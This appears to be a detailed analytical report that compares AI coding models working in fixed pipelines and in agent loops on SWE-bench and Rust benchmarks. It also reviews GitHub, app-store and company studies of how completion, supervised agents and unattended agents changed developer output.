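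The table covers SWE-bench Verified. For each of the models from Zan and colleagues, it uses the better of the two agents, which slightly favours the loop. For the Gemini models, "without a loop" means the single long prompt.

| Model and release date | Without a loop | With a loop | Difference in points | Cost per task, without / with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | 38.0% | 18.8% | −19.2 | $2.60 / $0.87 | Jiang and colleagues |
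| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 42.4% | 39.0% | −3.4 | $0.20 / $0.21 | Zan and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 36.2% | 25.6% | −10.6 | $0.13 / $0.08 | Zan and colleagues |
| o1, December 2024 | 48.2% | 28.8% | −19.4 | $0.74 / $3.75 | Zan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 42.2% | 26.0% | −16.2 | $0.01 / $0.01 | Zan and colleagues |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 46.4% | 28.6% | −17.8 | $0.05 / $0.27 | Zan and colleagues |
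| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 44.6% | 52.2% | +7.6 | $0.18 / $0.20 | Zan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 50.8% | 46.4% | −4.4 | $2.60 / $0.87 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 51.8% | 65.8% | +14.0 | Not given | *Kimi K2*; AnotherWrapper |

The Gemini costs are averages over several experiments. With 500 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so gaps of three or four points are weak evidence.

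Of the nine models that Zan and colleagues tested, all but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in the pipeline. So for most models of 2024 and early 2025, being free to choose the next step made the results worse, at least in these agents.

The published GPT-4o results collected in *SWE-Fixer* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) agree, with 38.8% for Agentless and 23.0% for SWE-agent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, *SWE-Fixer* lists 53.0% for OpenHands and 50.8% for Agentless, so the two methods were about equal with that model.

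### The loop compared with a newer model

The two Claude models fill in the four measurements proposed at the start of the report, with Agentless as the version without agency.

| | Agentless pipeline | OpenHands agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6% | 52.2% |

The score rises by 9.8 points from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Changing only the model raises it by 2.2 points, and changing only the scaffold lowers it by 3.4. Together, these changes would have lowered the score by 1.2 points, so 11 points come from combining the newer model with the loop. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loop fixed 17% more bugs than the pipeline did, and with Kimi K2 it fixed 27% more.

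Newer models brought larger gains inside an agent loop. In scores collected by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Kimi-Dev*, Anthropic's models in an agent scaffold rose from 49.0% in October 2024 to 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May, a gain of almost 24 points in seven months. Newer models also raised scores in pipelines, but more slowly. In an Agentless-style pipeline that generated 40 patches and 40 tests per task, DeepSeek-R1 went from 49.2% to 57.6% between its January and May 2025 versions.

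Companies' own charts can mix the effect of a stronger model with the effect of a different scaffold. One OpenAI chart shows o3-mini at 49.3% and o3 at 69.1%, but Yang and colleagues list the first as a pipeline result and the second as a result from OpenAI's internal agent. The 20-point jump therefore includes both changes.

### Whether the loop becomes more valuable

The loop's value rose from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet and was higher still for Kimi K2, but it didn't rise steadily with release date. OpenAI's o1 came out after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had the best pipeline score of Zan and colleagues' nine models, yet it did far worse in a loop than in a pipeline. A model could evidently reason well about a bug without being able to run its own investigation well.

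Training is a likely reason. Xie and colleagues thought open models of the time lacked the planning and tool-use skills agents need. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 partly by having it interact with real and simulated environments. As with codex-1, that training favours the loop in any comparison, so it may account for part of the 14-point gap.

The fit between model and scaffold also matters. Agentless scored 11% with Gemini 1.5 Pro until Jiang and colleagues fixed errors in how it read the model's replies, which raised the score to 32%. The 21-point gain is larger than any gap in the table. Scores also vary among agents using the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45.8% in Zan and colleagues' run of SWE-agent, 52.2% in their run of OpenHands, 58.0% in OpenHands' own report and 62.3% in the agent result that Yang and colleagues list. The model scored 44.6% without a loop, so the loop added between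 1 and 18 points, depending on the agent result used.

A trivial fault in the agent scaffold can also waste a good answer. On the Astropy bug, Zan and colleagues observed a model that issued several valid actions in one turn, but the scaffold executed only the last, which ended the attempt too early.

### Kimi-Dev: learning in a pipeline, then working in a loop

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Moonshot or Chinese universities, studied what kind of training agents need. They first trained Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model, for a pipeline and later converted it into an agent.

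Training started from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, and continued on about 150 billion tokens, mostly drawn from GitHub issues and code changes. The model was then trained on worked examples of reasoning about bugs. Finally, reinforcement learning gave it a reward of 1 when its edit passed the real tests and 0 otherwise. The model learned to fix a bug and to write a test that exposes it, but it never had to decide which to do next.

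At test time the pipeline produces 40 patches and 40 tests. It discards tests that don't fail on the original code, runs each patch against the remaining ones, and gives the patch a score of

S = FP/F + PP/P

F is the number of test cases that fail before the patch, and FP is how many of those the patch makes pass. P is the number that pass beforehand, and PP is how many of those still pass. Suppose ten cases fail and 100 pass on the original code. A patch that fixes eight and keeps 95 passing scores 0.80 + 0.95 = 1.75. One that fixes nine but keeps only 70 passing scores 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60, so it ranks lower.

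Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test, and 60.4% with 40 of each, which was the best result for a pipeline at the time.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent. The resulting agent solved 48.6% of the tasks in a single attempt, almost the same as the pipeline with one patch and one test. But in ten tries, the agent found a correct fix for 74.0% of them, while the pipeline needed 30 tries to reach 73.8%. These last two figures assume a perfect judge, and a correct fix among many tries is only useful if something can pick it out.

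The pipeline training made the model much easier to turn into an agent. The original Qwen model needed about 400 million tokens of agent records to reach its best score, and Kimi-Dev matched that score with about 8 million. A good coding agent seems to rely largely on skill at finding faults and editing code, which a model can learn without choosing its own next step.

The researchers also ran the agent three times on the 500 tasks and checked its code when it had finished its first complete fix but had not yet tested it. Of the 1,500 attempts, 605 were already correct. Testing and revising raised the total by 113, or 19%, so about five in six of the successes didn't depend on feedback about the fix. But the agent had already explored the project freely and could have run a script to reproduce the bug, so the 19% is only part of the loop's contribution.

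### Running tests without choosing the next step

An agent and Agentless both run code, so comparing them measures only the value of letting the model decide what to run and what to do afterwards. Gwern's argument that acting improves the answers covers both running code and making those decisions, so the benefit of running tests needs measuring separately.

Kimi-Dev's score rose from 48.0% to 60.4% entirely from generating more patches and tests and running them in a set order. This 12-point gain is larger than the one Claude 3.7 Sonnet got from the agent loop, although it takes up to 1,600 pairings of patches and tests per bug. Three patches and three tests did better than a majority vote among 40 patches.

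*AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite. A single call solved 14% of the tasks, and a free-form loop of up to ten steps solved 12%. The third system planned its steps in advance, wrote a patch, tested it and sent any error back for up to three repairs. It solved 40%. On a sample of 100 tasks, removing the test writer cut the number this system solved from 42 to 28, and removing the repair step instead cut it to 31. The system cost $0.14 per task, compared with $0.05 for a single call.

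On these figures, most of the benefit usually credited to agents would come from a feedback routine that a programmer can write in advance. But the paper's "patch rate" is lower than its success rate for every system, which can't be right if the term means the share of tasks with a usable patch. Its reported costs are also about 1.7 times what its token counts and prices imply. The direction of the result is plausible because it agrees with Kimi-Dev, but the 26-point gain over a single call deserves little weight.

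### Larger changes

Bugs that take 14 lines to fix may not need much investigation. Xiang and colleagues built a harder benchmark from 500 issues in projects written in Rust, a language with a strict compiler. The average fix changes 140 lines in almost ten files. They ran four models in several scaffolds, and the table again uses the better of OpenHands and SWE-agent.

| Model | Agentless | Better agent | Difference in points | Cost per task, without / with |
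|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 6.6% | +1.2 | $0.89 / $1.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.2% | 21.2% | +14.0 | $1.47 / $3.81 |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 8.2% | +0.4 | $0.61 / $2.13 |
| Qwen3 | 3.2% | 5.0% | +1.8 | $0.35 / $0.35 |

The agent loop nearly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate but made little difference to the other models. Claude's agent also cost slightly less per fixed bug than its pipeline, at about $18 against $20. GPT-4o's agent cost $28 per fixed bug, compared with $16 for its pipeline.

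OpenHands had a much larger advantage on bigger changes. Across all four models combined, it solved 48 tasks with patches of up to 15 lines, and Agentless solved 43. Between 15 and 150 lines, OpenHands solved another 57 and Agentless only 14. Zan and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven languages other than Python. When the correct fix touched a single file, Agentless beat both agents in five of the seven.

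These results support the objection that short bug fixes understate the value of agents. Part of the gap may come from the design of Agentless, which rarely edited more than one file or about 15 lines. A pipeline built to plan changes across many files might do better. An agent loop didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the hardest Python tasks in Zan and colleagues' data, which would take a person more than an hour. The model solved 11% of them with either method.

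Running the code was especially important in Rust. When Xiang and colleagues stopped OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from reproducing the bug first, its success rate fell by 42%. When the agent did reproduce a bug, it reran the test that reproduced it 4.7 times on average to gather information and check its patch. More than half of its failures to reproduce a bug came from problems with the project's setup, such as a wrong path or a misconfigured dependency, and the steps for solving these are hard to write in advance.

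The Rust results also cast doubt on the low agent costs in the first table. For the same model and agent on Rust tasks, Zan and colleagues report $0.25 per task and Xiang and colleagues report $3.81. The projects differ, but a 15-fold gap suggests that the two groups calculated costs differently. An agent sends its growing record back to the model at every step, and Zan and colleagues may have counted that text only once. In practice, a loop probably costs several times as much as a pipeline with few candidates.

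### Answers in the training data

The issues in SWE-bench and their fixes are public, and most models are trained on large amounts of public code. A model's training data may therefore include the correct patch, a problem researchers call contamination.

Contamination affects both sides of a comparison that holds the model fixed, but perhaps not equally. A model that has memorized the answer gains less from exploring, running the code or revising. Contamination could thus raise the pipeline's score more than the agent's and make the loop look less useful than it would be on a new bug. This is a reasonable guess, but none of the comparisons above tests it.

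Scores in other languages are consistent with the suspicion but don't prove it. On tasks that reviewers thought a developer could finish within 15 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands solved 72% in Python and 21% in Rust. With Agentless, it solved 64% and 11%. Labelled difficulty can't explain such a large drop. But models also see much more Python in training, and both scaffolds were developed on Python. For the other languages, Zan and colleagues also removed the Agentless stage that tests and selects patches.

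The prompts in Kumar and colleagues' single-call test probably included some code, since they averaged 5,000 tokens, far longer than a typical issue. They describe the prompt as containing the problem statement. If it contained nothing else, then in 14% of cases GPT-4o correctly edited files it hadn't been shown, which might be another sign of memorisation.

Yang and colleagues excluded every project in SWE-bench Verified from Kimi-Dev's additional GitHub training, and the model still scored 60.4%. However, they couldn't remove whatever the original Qwen model had already learned. The result is therefore good evidence that a pipeline can score highly without further exposure to the answers, but not that Kimi-Dev's score is free of contamination.

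### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a standard test of the best models. Vals AI, an independent tester, has archived its SWE-bench page. Moonshot published Verified scores for Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 but didn't run the benchmark again for K2.7-Code, according to SemiAnalysis.

Several newer benchmarks test different or longer tasks. *SWE-EVO* (2025) covers longer-term software evolution, and *Active-SWE* (2026) tests whether agents can find and fix bugs without an issue report. Developers also report that leading models score between 83% and 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only between 13% and 42% on SWE-Marathon, so the harder tests still leave plenty of room to compare models.

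It has become harder to compare a model with and without a loop. Vals AI gave every model the same simple agent with one tool, a command line, so that differences in score would reflect the model. That is a good way to measure model quality, but it doesn't test the models without a loop. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's index covered 282 models and had a published Agentless score for only two of them. Although some of the studies above appeared in 2026, the newest model in their paired results is Kimi K2, from July 2025. Those results can't show how much today's much stronger models would lose in a fixed pipeline.

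## GitHub activity across three generations of tools

The benchmark comparisons hold the model fixed, but they cover only bug fixes with ready-made tests. Demirer and colleagues studied everyday work by following more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and early 2026. They estimated how output changed after developers adopted code completion, a supervised agent or an unattended agent, using the same method for each. Each kind of tool arrived with newer models, so the estimates compare whole products and don't separate the effect of autonomy from that of model quality.

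Demirer and colleagues disclose that two of them, Mert Demirer and Leon Musolff, are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which also supplied some of the data. The results don't obviously favour the company, since Copilot's supervised agent had the smallest effect of any agent people worked with directly, measured by commits.

### How the study compares developers

The researchers first worked out when each person started using a tool. Microsoft's records gave the dates for Copilot's completion in 2022, when it was the only AI feature in the subscription, and for Copilot's agent mode in 2025. Claude Code automatically reads a file called CLAUDE.md, so they used a developer's first change to such a file as the adoption date. Unattended agents leave clearer traces, because Copilot's coding agent opens pull requests from its own account and Codex marks its pull requests with a recognisable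 label.

Each adopter was then paired with a developer from one year earlier who had never adopted any of the tools. The two had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks, and the earlier developer had opened a pull request on the matching date or in the matching week. People often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so comparing them with idle developers would overstate the tool's effect. Going back a year reduces the risk that the comparison group was using the same tools undetected.

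The researchers divided each person's weekly output by that person's own average before adoption. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9, a rise of 125%, while the matched developer goes from 4 to 5, a rise of 25%, the estimated effect for the pair is 100%. The main results are averages of these differences over weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, to exclude an early burst of experimentation.

Most people who adopt an unattended agent also use supervised ones, so the researchers split these people's commits into two groups. Commits inside pull requests that an agent opened count towards the unattended agent. Any increase in the rest counts towards supervised agents. If a developer delegates a fix they would otherwise have written themselves, this method overstates the usefulness of unattended agents and understates that of supervised ones, but the total stays the same.

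The data cover only public projects. Microsoft's internal records for November 2025 show that the method found 24% of the people using Copilot's unattended agent. The others used it only in private projects, which include most company code.

### More commits, but few more releases

The effects shrink at each step from lines of code towards a published version.

| Weekly output | Completion | Supervised agents | Unattended agents |
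|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The three effects on commits add up to 179%, and code completion accounts for about a fifth of that. The effects on releases add up to 30%, and completion accounts for a third. If the effects multiply instead of adding, completion's share is about a quarter for commits and still about a third for releases. Either way, completion, which involves no autonomy, accounts for a larger share of the gain in finished software than of the gain in coding activity.

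These shares may understate what completion could do. For someone who had never used AI before adopting an agent in 2025, the agent's estimate includes their whole improvement, even any part that completion would have provided. For people who already used completion or chat, it includes only their further improvement after adopting an agent.

The release results vary between products. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters (standard error 6 points), 1% among adopters of Copilot's agent mode (8 points) and 0.2% among Codex adopters (4 points). The last two are indistinguishable from zero. The combined 20% increase also includes adopters of Copilot's unattended agent, counting only the work they did outside the agent's pull requests. Their releases rose by 38%, and they make up about half of the developers in the release sample.

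Supervised agents raised the number of projects people worked on by 26%, which could alone explain the 20% rise in releases. Each week, the researchers took the projects a developer had worked on during the past 12 weeks and counted how many published a release, even if someone else published it. Suppose a developer contributes to ten projects, and on average one of them publishes a release each week. If an agent lets the developer contribute to 12 similar projects, the count rises by 20% even though no project publishes more often.

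The count may also miss some gains. The researchers had to exclude most developers because their projects had no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. Someone who published their first program with an agent's help would not appear in the result.

### Who gained most

The percentages weight every developer equally. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. This weighting affects the results a great deal because less active developers gained much more in percentage terms.

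| Developers, by earlier activity | Completion: commits per week before | Completion: effect | Supervised agents: commits per week before | Supervised agents: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.9 | +85% | 0.4 | +217% |
| Next quarter | 3.3 | +26% | 1.5 | +113% |
| Next quarter | 7.8 | +21% | 4.2 | +79% |
| Most active quarter | 24.4 | +21% | 20.7 | +62% |

A separate analysis that divides developers into tenths shows an even sharper decline. Supervised agents raised the number of commits by 12% in the tenth of developers with the most previous commits. In the tenth with the most previous releases, releases changed by −0.7%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Those developers produce a large part of all public software, so total output probably rose by much less than the headline percentages.

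Completion looks much closer to agents in the number of commits added than in percentage terms. It added about 3.5 commits a week per adopter, compared with 4.1 for Claude Code and 1.2 for Copilot's agent mode. People who adopted completion had averaged 18 commits a week beforehand, about three times as many as those who adopted agents, so a smaller percentage increase meant a similar number of extra commits.

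### What happened with tools that contain no AI

Adopters may have been about to get busier anyway, for reasons their earlier activity didn't reveal. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two products without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and the researchers detected its adoption from a file in the project, as they did for Claude Code.

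Activity rose sharply for both products, but the increase mostly faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher for GitHub Pro, which could easily be chance, and 23% higher for Docker. Some of Docker's 23% may be a real benefit to developers, so the researchers treat it as the most that bias could explain. Subtracting it from the effect of supervised agents still leaves an increase of 86%.

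That is good evidence that the rise in commits among agent users is real. The evidence for a rise among completion users is weaker, because Docker's results look much like completion's at every level.

| Weekly output | Completion | Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +23% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +4% |
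| Releases | +10% | +12% |

If all of Docker's effect were bias and completion had the same bias, completion's gain would be 13% in commits and zero in releases. The release gain for supervised agents would fall to 8%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. Claude Code's 29% would still be clearly above Docker's 12%.

That is a worst case. In raw numbers, developers who adopted Docker made no more commits than before, while those who adopted code completion made 3.5 more a week. The randomised company trials also found more pull requests among completion users, so at least some of completion's benefit is real.

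### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each level of software work combines material from the level below with further effort. Turning lines into a working file, for example, takes checking and design decisions. If y is the output of a level, x the material from below and e the effort applied at that level, then

y = [α·x^ρ + (1 − α)·e^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

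where α sets how much weight the material gets. The key quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and extra material is useless without matching effort. When σ is above 1, a large enough supply of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose a tool multiplies x by a factor G and people put in the same effort as before. Output then grows by the factor

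G′ = [θ·G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when x rises by 1%. The researchers chose the values of θ and σ that best reproduced completion's results, because completion helps only with writing code and so affects the higher levels only indirectly. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3:

G′ = [0.75·G⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Code completion raised lines of code by 228%, so G starts at 3.28. Then G⁻³ is 0.028, and the bracket is 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25 = 0.271. Raising 0.271 to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, so the model predicts 54% more files. The measured increase was 51%. For commits, G is 1.54, the bracket is 0.453 and the result is 1.30, or 30% more. Repeating the calculation three more times gives predicted increases of 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases.

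In the model, if code became unlimited and free, G⁻³ would fall to zero and G′ would be 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Files could therefore rise by at most 59%, and releases, after the remaining four steps, by at most 9.5%. The model already predicts a 9.1% rise in releases from completion, so by this account completion in 2022 had delivered nearly all the extra releases that faster code writing could ever bring. The reasoning resembles Amdahl's law, with a separate limit at each level.

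The exact ceiling is not very reliable. The researchers fitted two parameters to five measurements, assumed the same values at every level, and held human effort fixed even though people can shift their time from writing to reviewing. They describe the model as highly stylised. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 would raise the ceiling for files from 59% to 300%.

The same formula also fits Docker fairly well, even though Docker doesn't write code as people type. Starting from Docker's 183% rise in lines of code, the formula predicts increases of 52%, 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% for the five higher levels. The measured increases were 68%, 23%, 22%, 4% and 12%. The downward slope could partly reflect the measures used, if lines of code change more than releases do when someone gets busier. Human bottlenecks are still a plausible explanation, but the slope alone is weak evidence for them.

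### Where agents exceed the prediction

The researchers next estimated what agents would achieve if, like completion, they only made code faster to write. They applied the formula to each agent's measured effect on lines of code, using the same θ and σ.

| Weekly output | Supervised: predicted | Supervised: measured | Unattended: predicted | Unattended: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +58% | +187% | +58% | +52% |
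| Commits | +32% | +109% | +32% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +20% | +65% | +20% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +13% | +26% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +20% | Not predicted | Not measured |

Supervised agents increased files, commits and pull requests by more than three times the predicted amount. Unattended agents had about the predicted effect except on pull requests, which they also increased by more than three times the predicted amount. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents help directly with the later steps, by editing several files together, summarising changes for review or opening the pull request.

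Agents tend to write longer code than people do, but inflated line counts can't explain the gap. If half the lines were padding, supervised agents would multiply useful lines by 4.2 instead of 8.4. The predicted increase in files would fall only from 58% to 57%, because the formula is already close to its maximum.

Padding could still inflate the number of files directly. Developers who use agents might also split the same work into more commits. The researchers report that the average commit didn't get shorter, which is evidence against such splitting, but wordy code can keep commits just as long even when each contains less work.

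A simpler explanation for the gap for unattended agents is that these products deliver each finished task as a pull request, and the study counts pull requests when they are opened, whether or not anyone merges them. A fixed pipeline that opened a pull request for every bug report would also exceed the prediction, so the result is stronger evidence for the effect of automation than for the effect of agency.

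Agents may also help with the remaining bottlenecks as they improve. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer thinks some of these bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI still does badly, while others come from ways of working that predate AI. He recommends smaller teams and moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. These changes could increase the number of releases even if the tools don't improve.

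### What happened when the models improved

The study also has some direct evidence on model quality, from a separate analysis of people who adopted a tool within three weeks of its launch. Everyone in such a group had used the tool for about the same length of time on any given date, so a sudden change on one date is more likely to come from the product than from gradual learning.

Activity among Copilot's early adopters showed no upward trend after an initial burst in mid-2022. As far as the researchers know, the model behind Copilot's completions didn't change until February 2023, after this period ended, and had no major upgrade until November 2023.

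By contrast, Claude Code's effect on its early adopters' commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models. It rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. Among all Claude Code adopters, the average effect was 186% in the first ten weeks, 140% in the next ten and 199% in the ten after that.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice, drove the later growth. They also cite *Returns to Intelligence* (Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, 2026), which found that Cursor users sent agents 44% more messages per week after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, especially for complex tasks. Message counts measure use rather than finished work, but the timing of the increase is consistent with their conclusion.

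The jump is the study's best evidence that model quality affects everyday output even when the way of working stays roughly the same. But the data cover only a couple of months after Opus 4.5 came out, and Anthropic may have improved the Claude Code software during the same period. The effect didn't rise after Opus 4.1, so a new model doesn't always bring a visible gain.

The jump also doesn't mean that autonomy was unimportant. Everyone in this group was using an agent, and on SWE-bench, newer models had raised scores faster in an agent loop than in a pipeline. The researchers would have needed a group using Opus 4.5 through chat to find out whether it helped people as much that way.

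### How much of the gain came from agency

Supervised agents raised commits by 109%, compared with 36% for completion. But the agents ran on models from 2025 and completion on one from 2022, and the study includes no estimate for completion with a 2025 model. That estimate might well be higher than 36%, since Google's completion tool supplied about nine times the share of new code in 2025 that it had in 2022.

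The users also differed, but their activity levels explain only part of the gap. Among developers who made 20 to 25 commits a week, completion raised commits by 21% and supervised agents by 62%. Among those who made three or four, the figures were 26% and 79%. The gap was much smaller among those who made about one, at 85% and 113%. The researchers suggest that Claude Code, which people mainly use by typing commands in a terminal, may also have attracted more sophisticated programmers who would have gained more from any tool.

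Comparing products from one company makes the gap almost disappear. The researchers used the same matching method for Copilot's completion and its agent mode.

| Weekly output | Copilot completion, 2022 | Copilot agent mode, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +471% |
| Commits | +36% | +43% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +21% |
| Releases | +10% | +1% |

The difference in commits is 7 points, with a standard error of about 7, so it could be due to chance. Agent mode used newer models and could take actions, but it provided no clear benefit beyond what completion had provided three years earlier.

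However, the comparison puts agent mode at a disadvantage in two ways. Many of its adopters had probably used completion or chat already, so their gains came on top of earlier ones. The researchers also excluded anyone who later used Copilot's unattended agent, to separate its effect from that of agent mode. Those users increased their other commits by 83%, and excluding such keen users probably lowered the estimate for agent mode.

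*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), another study of public projects, estimates that commits rose by 36% after projects with no earlier sign of AI tools started using agents. In projects that already used AI code editors, commits rose by 3%, with a plausible range from −14% to +23%. This suggests that part of the gain attributed to agents comes from having any capable AI help. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, because editors such as Cursor offer agents as well as completion, and the two sets of projects may have differed in other ways.

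These comparisons are evidence of a large gain from the agent products of 2025, at least in commits and especially for Claude Code. But some of the 73-point difference between completion and supervised agents comes from newer models and some from differences between the users, and the study gives no way to calculate how much comes from autonomy.

### More apps without more use

Changes among individual developers should eventually appear in totals for the whole industry. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed more than 5% of all commits to public GitHub projects. Merged pull requests and new projects both grew steadily from 2019 to 2024, then began to grow much faster in early 2025. Pull requests accelerated more than new projects, as the estimates for individual developers would suggest.

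Demirer and colleagues then checked whether more software was reaching the public. They collected records of new products from four online stores and measured how much use each month's new products got in their first three months.

| Store | New products per month | Use of new products |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025; about 100,000 in April 2026 | Roughly stable |
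| Google Play | About 42,000 in January 2025, after years of decline; about 60,000 by mid-2026 | Roughly stable |
| Chrome extensions | About 5,000 in 2023; about 13,000 by mid-2026 | Falling, as it was before agents |
| SourceForge | No acceleration | No increase |

Apple doesn't publish download counts, so the researchers used the number of customer ratings instead. Later figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower show a similar pattern. New App Store apps rose by 30% in 2025, to about 600,000, and then doubled in the first half of 2026, to about 560,000, according to Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*. Downloads rose by only 2% in that half-year, according to Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*.

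The timing fits agents better than completion, which had been widely available since 2022 without a similar surge on Apple's store. Chrome extensions are a partial exception, because their numbers began to rise in 2024, before agents were common. The researchers think completion may have been enough for such simple programs. The store records don't show which apps people made with AI, and some of the new apps may exist to meet demand for AI features.

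A growing share of new products attracted almost no users. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues argue that this rules out the possibility that people benefited by switching to apps that suit them better while total use stayed the same.

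That conclusion is too strong, because the number of apps with an audience can grow even as their share falls. If 40,000 apps appear in a month and 21% of them get at least ten ratings, 8,400 apps have a small audience. If 60,000 appear and the share is 14%, the number is still 8,400. With the 100,000 new apps of April 2026, the same 14% would be 14,000. More people may therefore have found a niche app they prefer, even though most new apps went almost unnoticed.

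The researchers offer two main explanations for the flat usage. The extra apps may be worse, because agents make it easy to publish a program that nobody has properly tested or polished. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people have limited time to find and try new ones. Usage may also respond too slowly for the change to show up in the period they could observe, and these stores don't include companies' internal software. If people's attention is the main limit, better or more autonomous models wouldn't raise total use by much.

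## What changed in projects and companies that adopted agents

When one developer makes more commits, the project doesn't necessarily move faster, because colleagues have to review and maintain the extra code. Several research teams have therefore followed whole projects or companies before and after they adopted agents. Some also checked whether code quality changed.

### Difference-in-differences

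Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Like the comparison of matched developers by Demirer and colleagues, it subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among adopters:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose projects that adopt an agent go from 20 commits a month to 30, while similar projects without one go from 18 to 22. The adopters gained 10 commits and the others gained 4, so the agent's effect is 6 commits a month. Without the agent, the adopters would presumably have reached 24, so it raised their output by 25%. Comparing only the adopters' output before and after would have given a gain of 50%.

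The calculation assumes that, without the agent, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If the adopters were preparing a big release and would have reached 28 commits anyway, the true effect is only 2 commits. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption and choose comparison projects with similar histories. When projects adopt in different months, late adopters can also serve as a comparison for early ones until they adopt the agent themselves.

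### Companies where the agent became the default

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way of generating code. Companies using Cursor then merged 39% more pull requests, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). The estimate comes from comparing 24 organisations that used Cursor with eight similar ones that didn't. LeadDev also reports that weekly merges rose by more than a quarter among those who adopted the agent, but doesn't explain why this figure is smaller.

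Merged pull requests are a better measure than opened ones, because someone accepted the work. But with only eight organisations in the comparison group, an unusual few months at one or two of them could shift the result noticeably. The 39% may also include the benefit of a better model, not just the agent. Cursor made its agent the default in February 2025 (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026, *Speed at the Cost of Quality*). Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that same month, and Cursor's users could choose Anthropic's models.

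Sarkar found no significant rise in the share of changes that companies soon reverted. The share of merges that fixed bugs fell, which LeadDev takes as a sign that the code was good, but the number of bug fixes could still have risen. For example, if 30 of 100 merges fixed bugs before adoption and 36 of 139 did afterwards, the share would have fallen from 30% to 26% while the number of fixes rose by a fifth.

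More experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code. The acceptance rate was 6% higher for each standard deviation of experience, according to the website Plushcap's summary of Cursor's announcement of the study. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more code overall, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* in the newsletter RDEL. In trials of code completion, by contrast, novices usually seemed to gain more. Judging a suggested line takes less skill than specifying a whole task and checking the result. But experienced developers may have given the agent tasks it was likely to get right, and a higher acceptance rate doesn't mean their output rose more.

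### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied 806 public projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first commit of a file containing instructions for Cursor. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that never added such a file but had the same main programming language and similar activity in the six months before adoption. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer.

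The speed gain was large but brief. In the first month, commits rose by 55% and projects added three to five times as many lines of code. In the second month, commits were up only 14.5%, and after that neither measure rose significantly. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, commits were 3% higher, which could be chance, and lines added were 29% higher.

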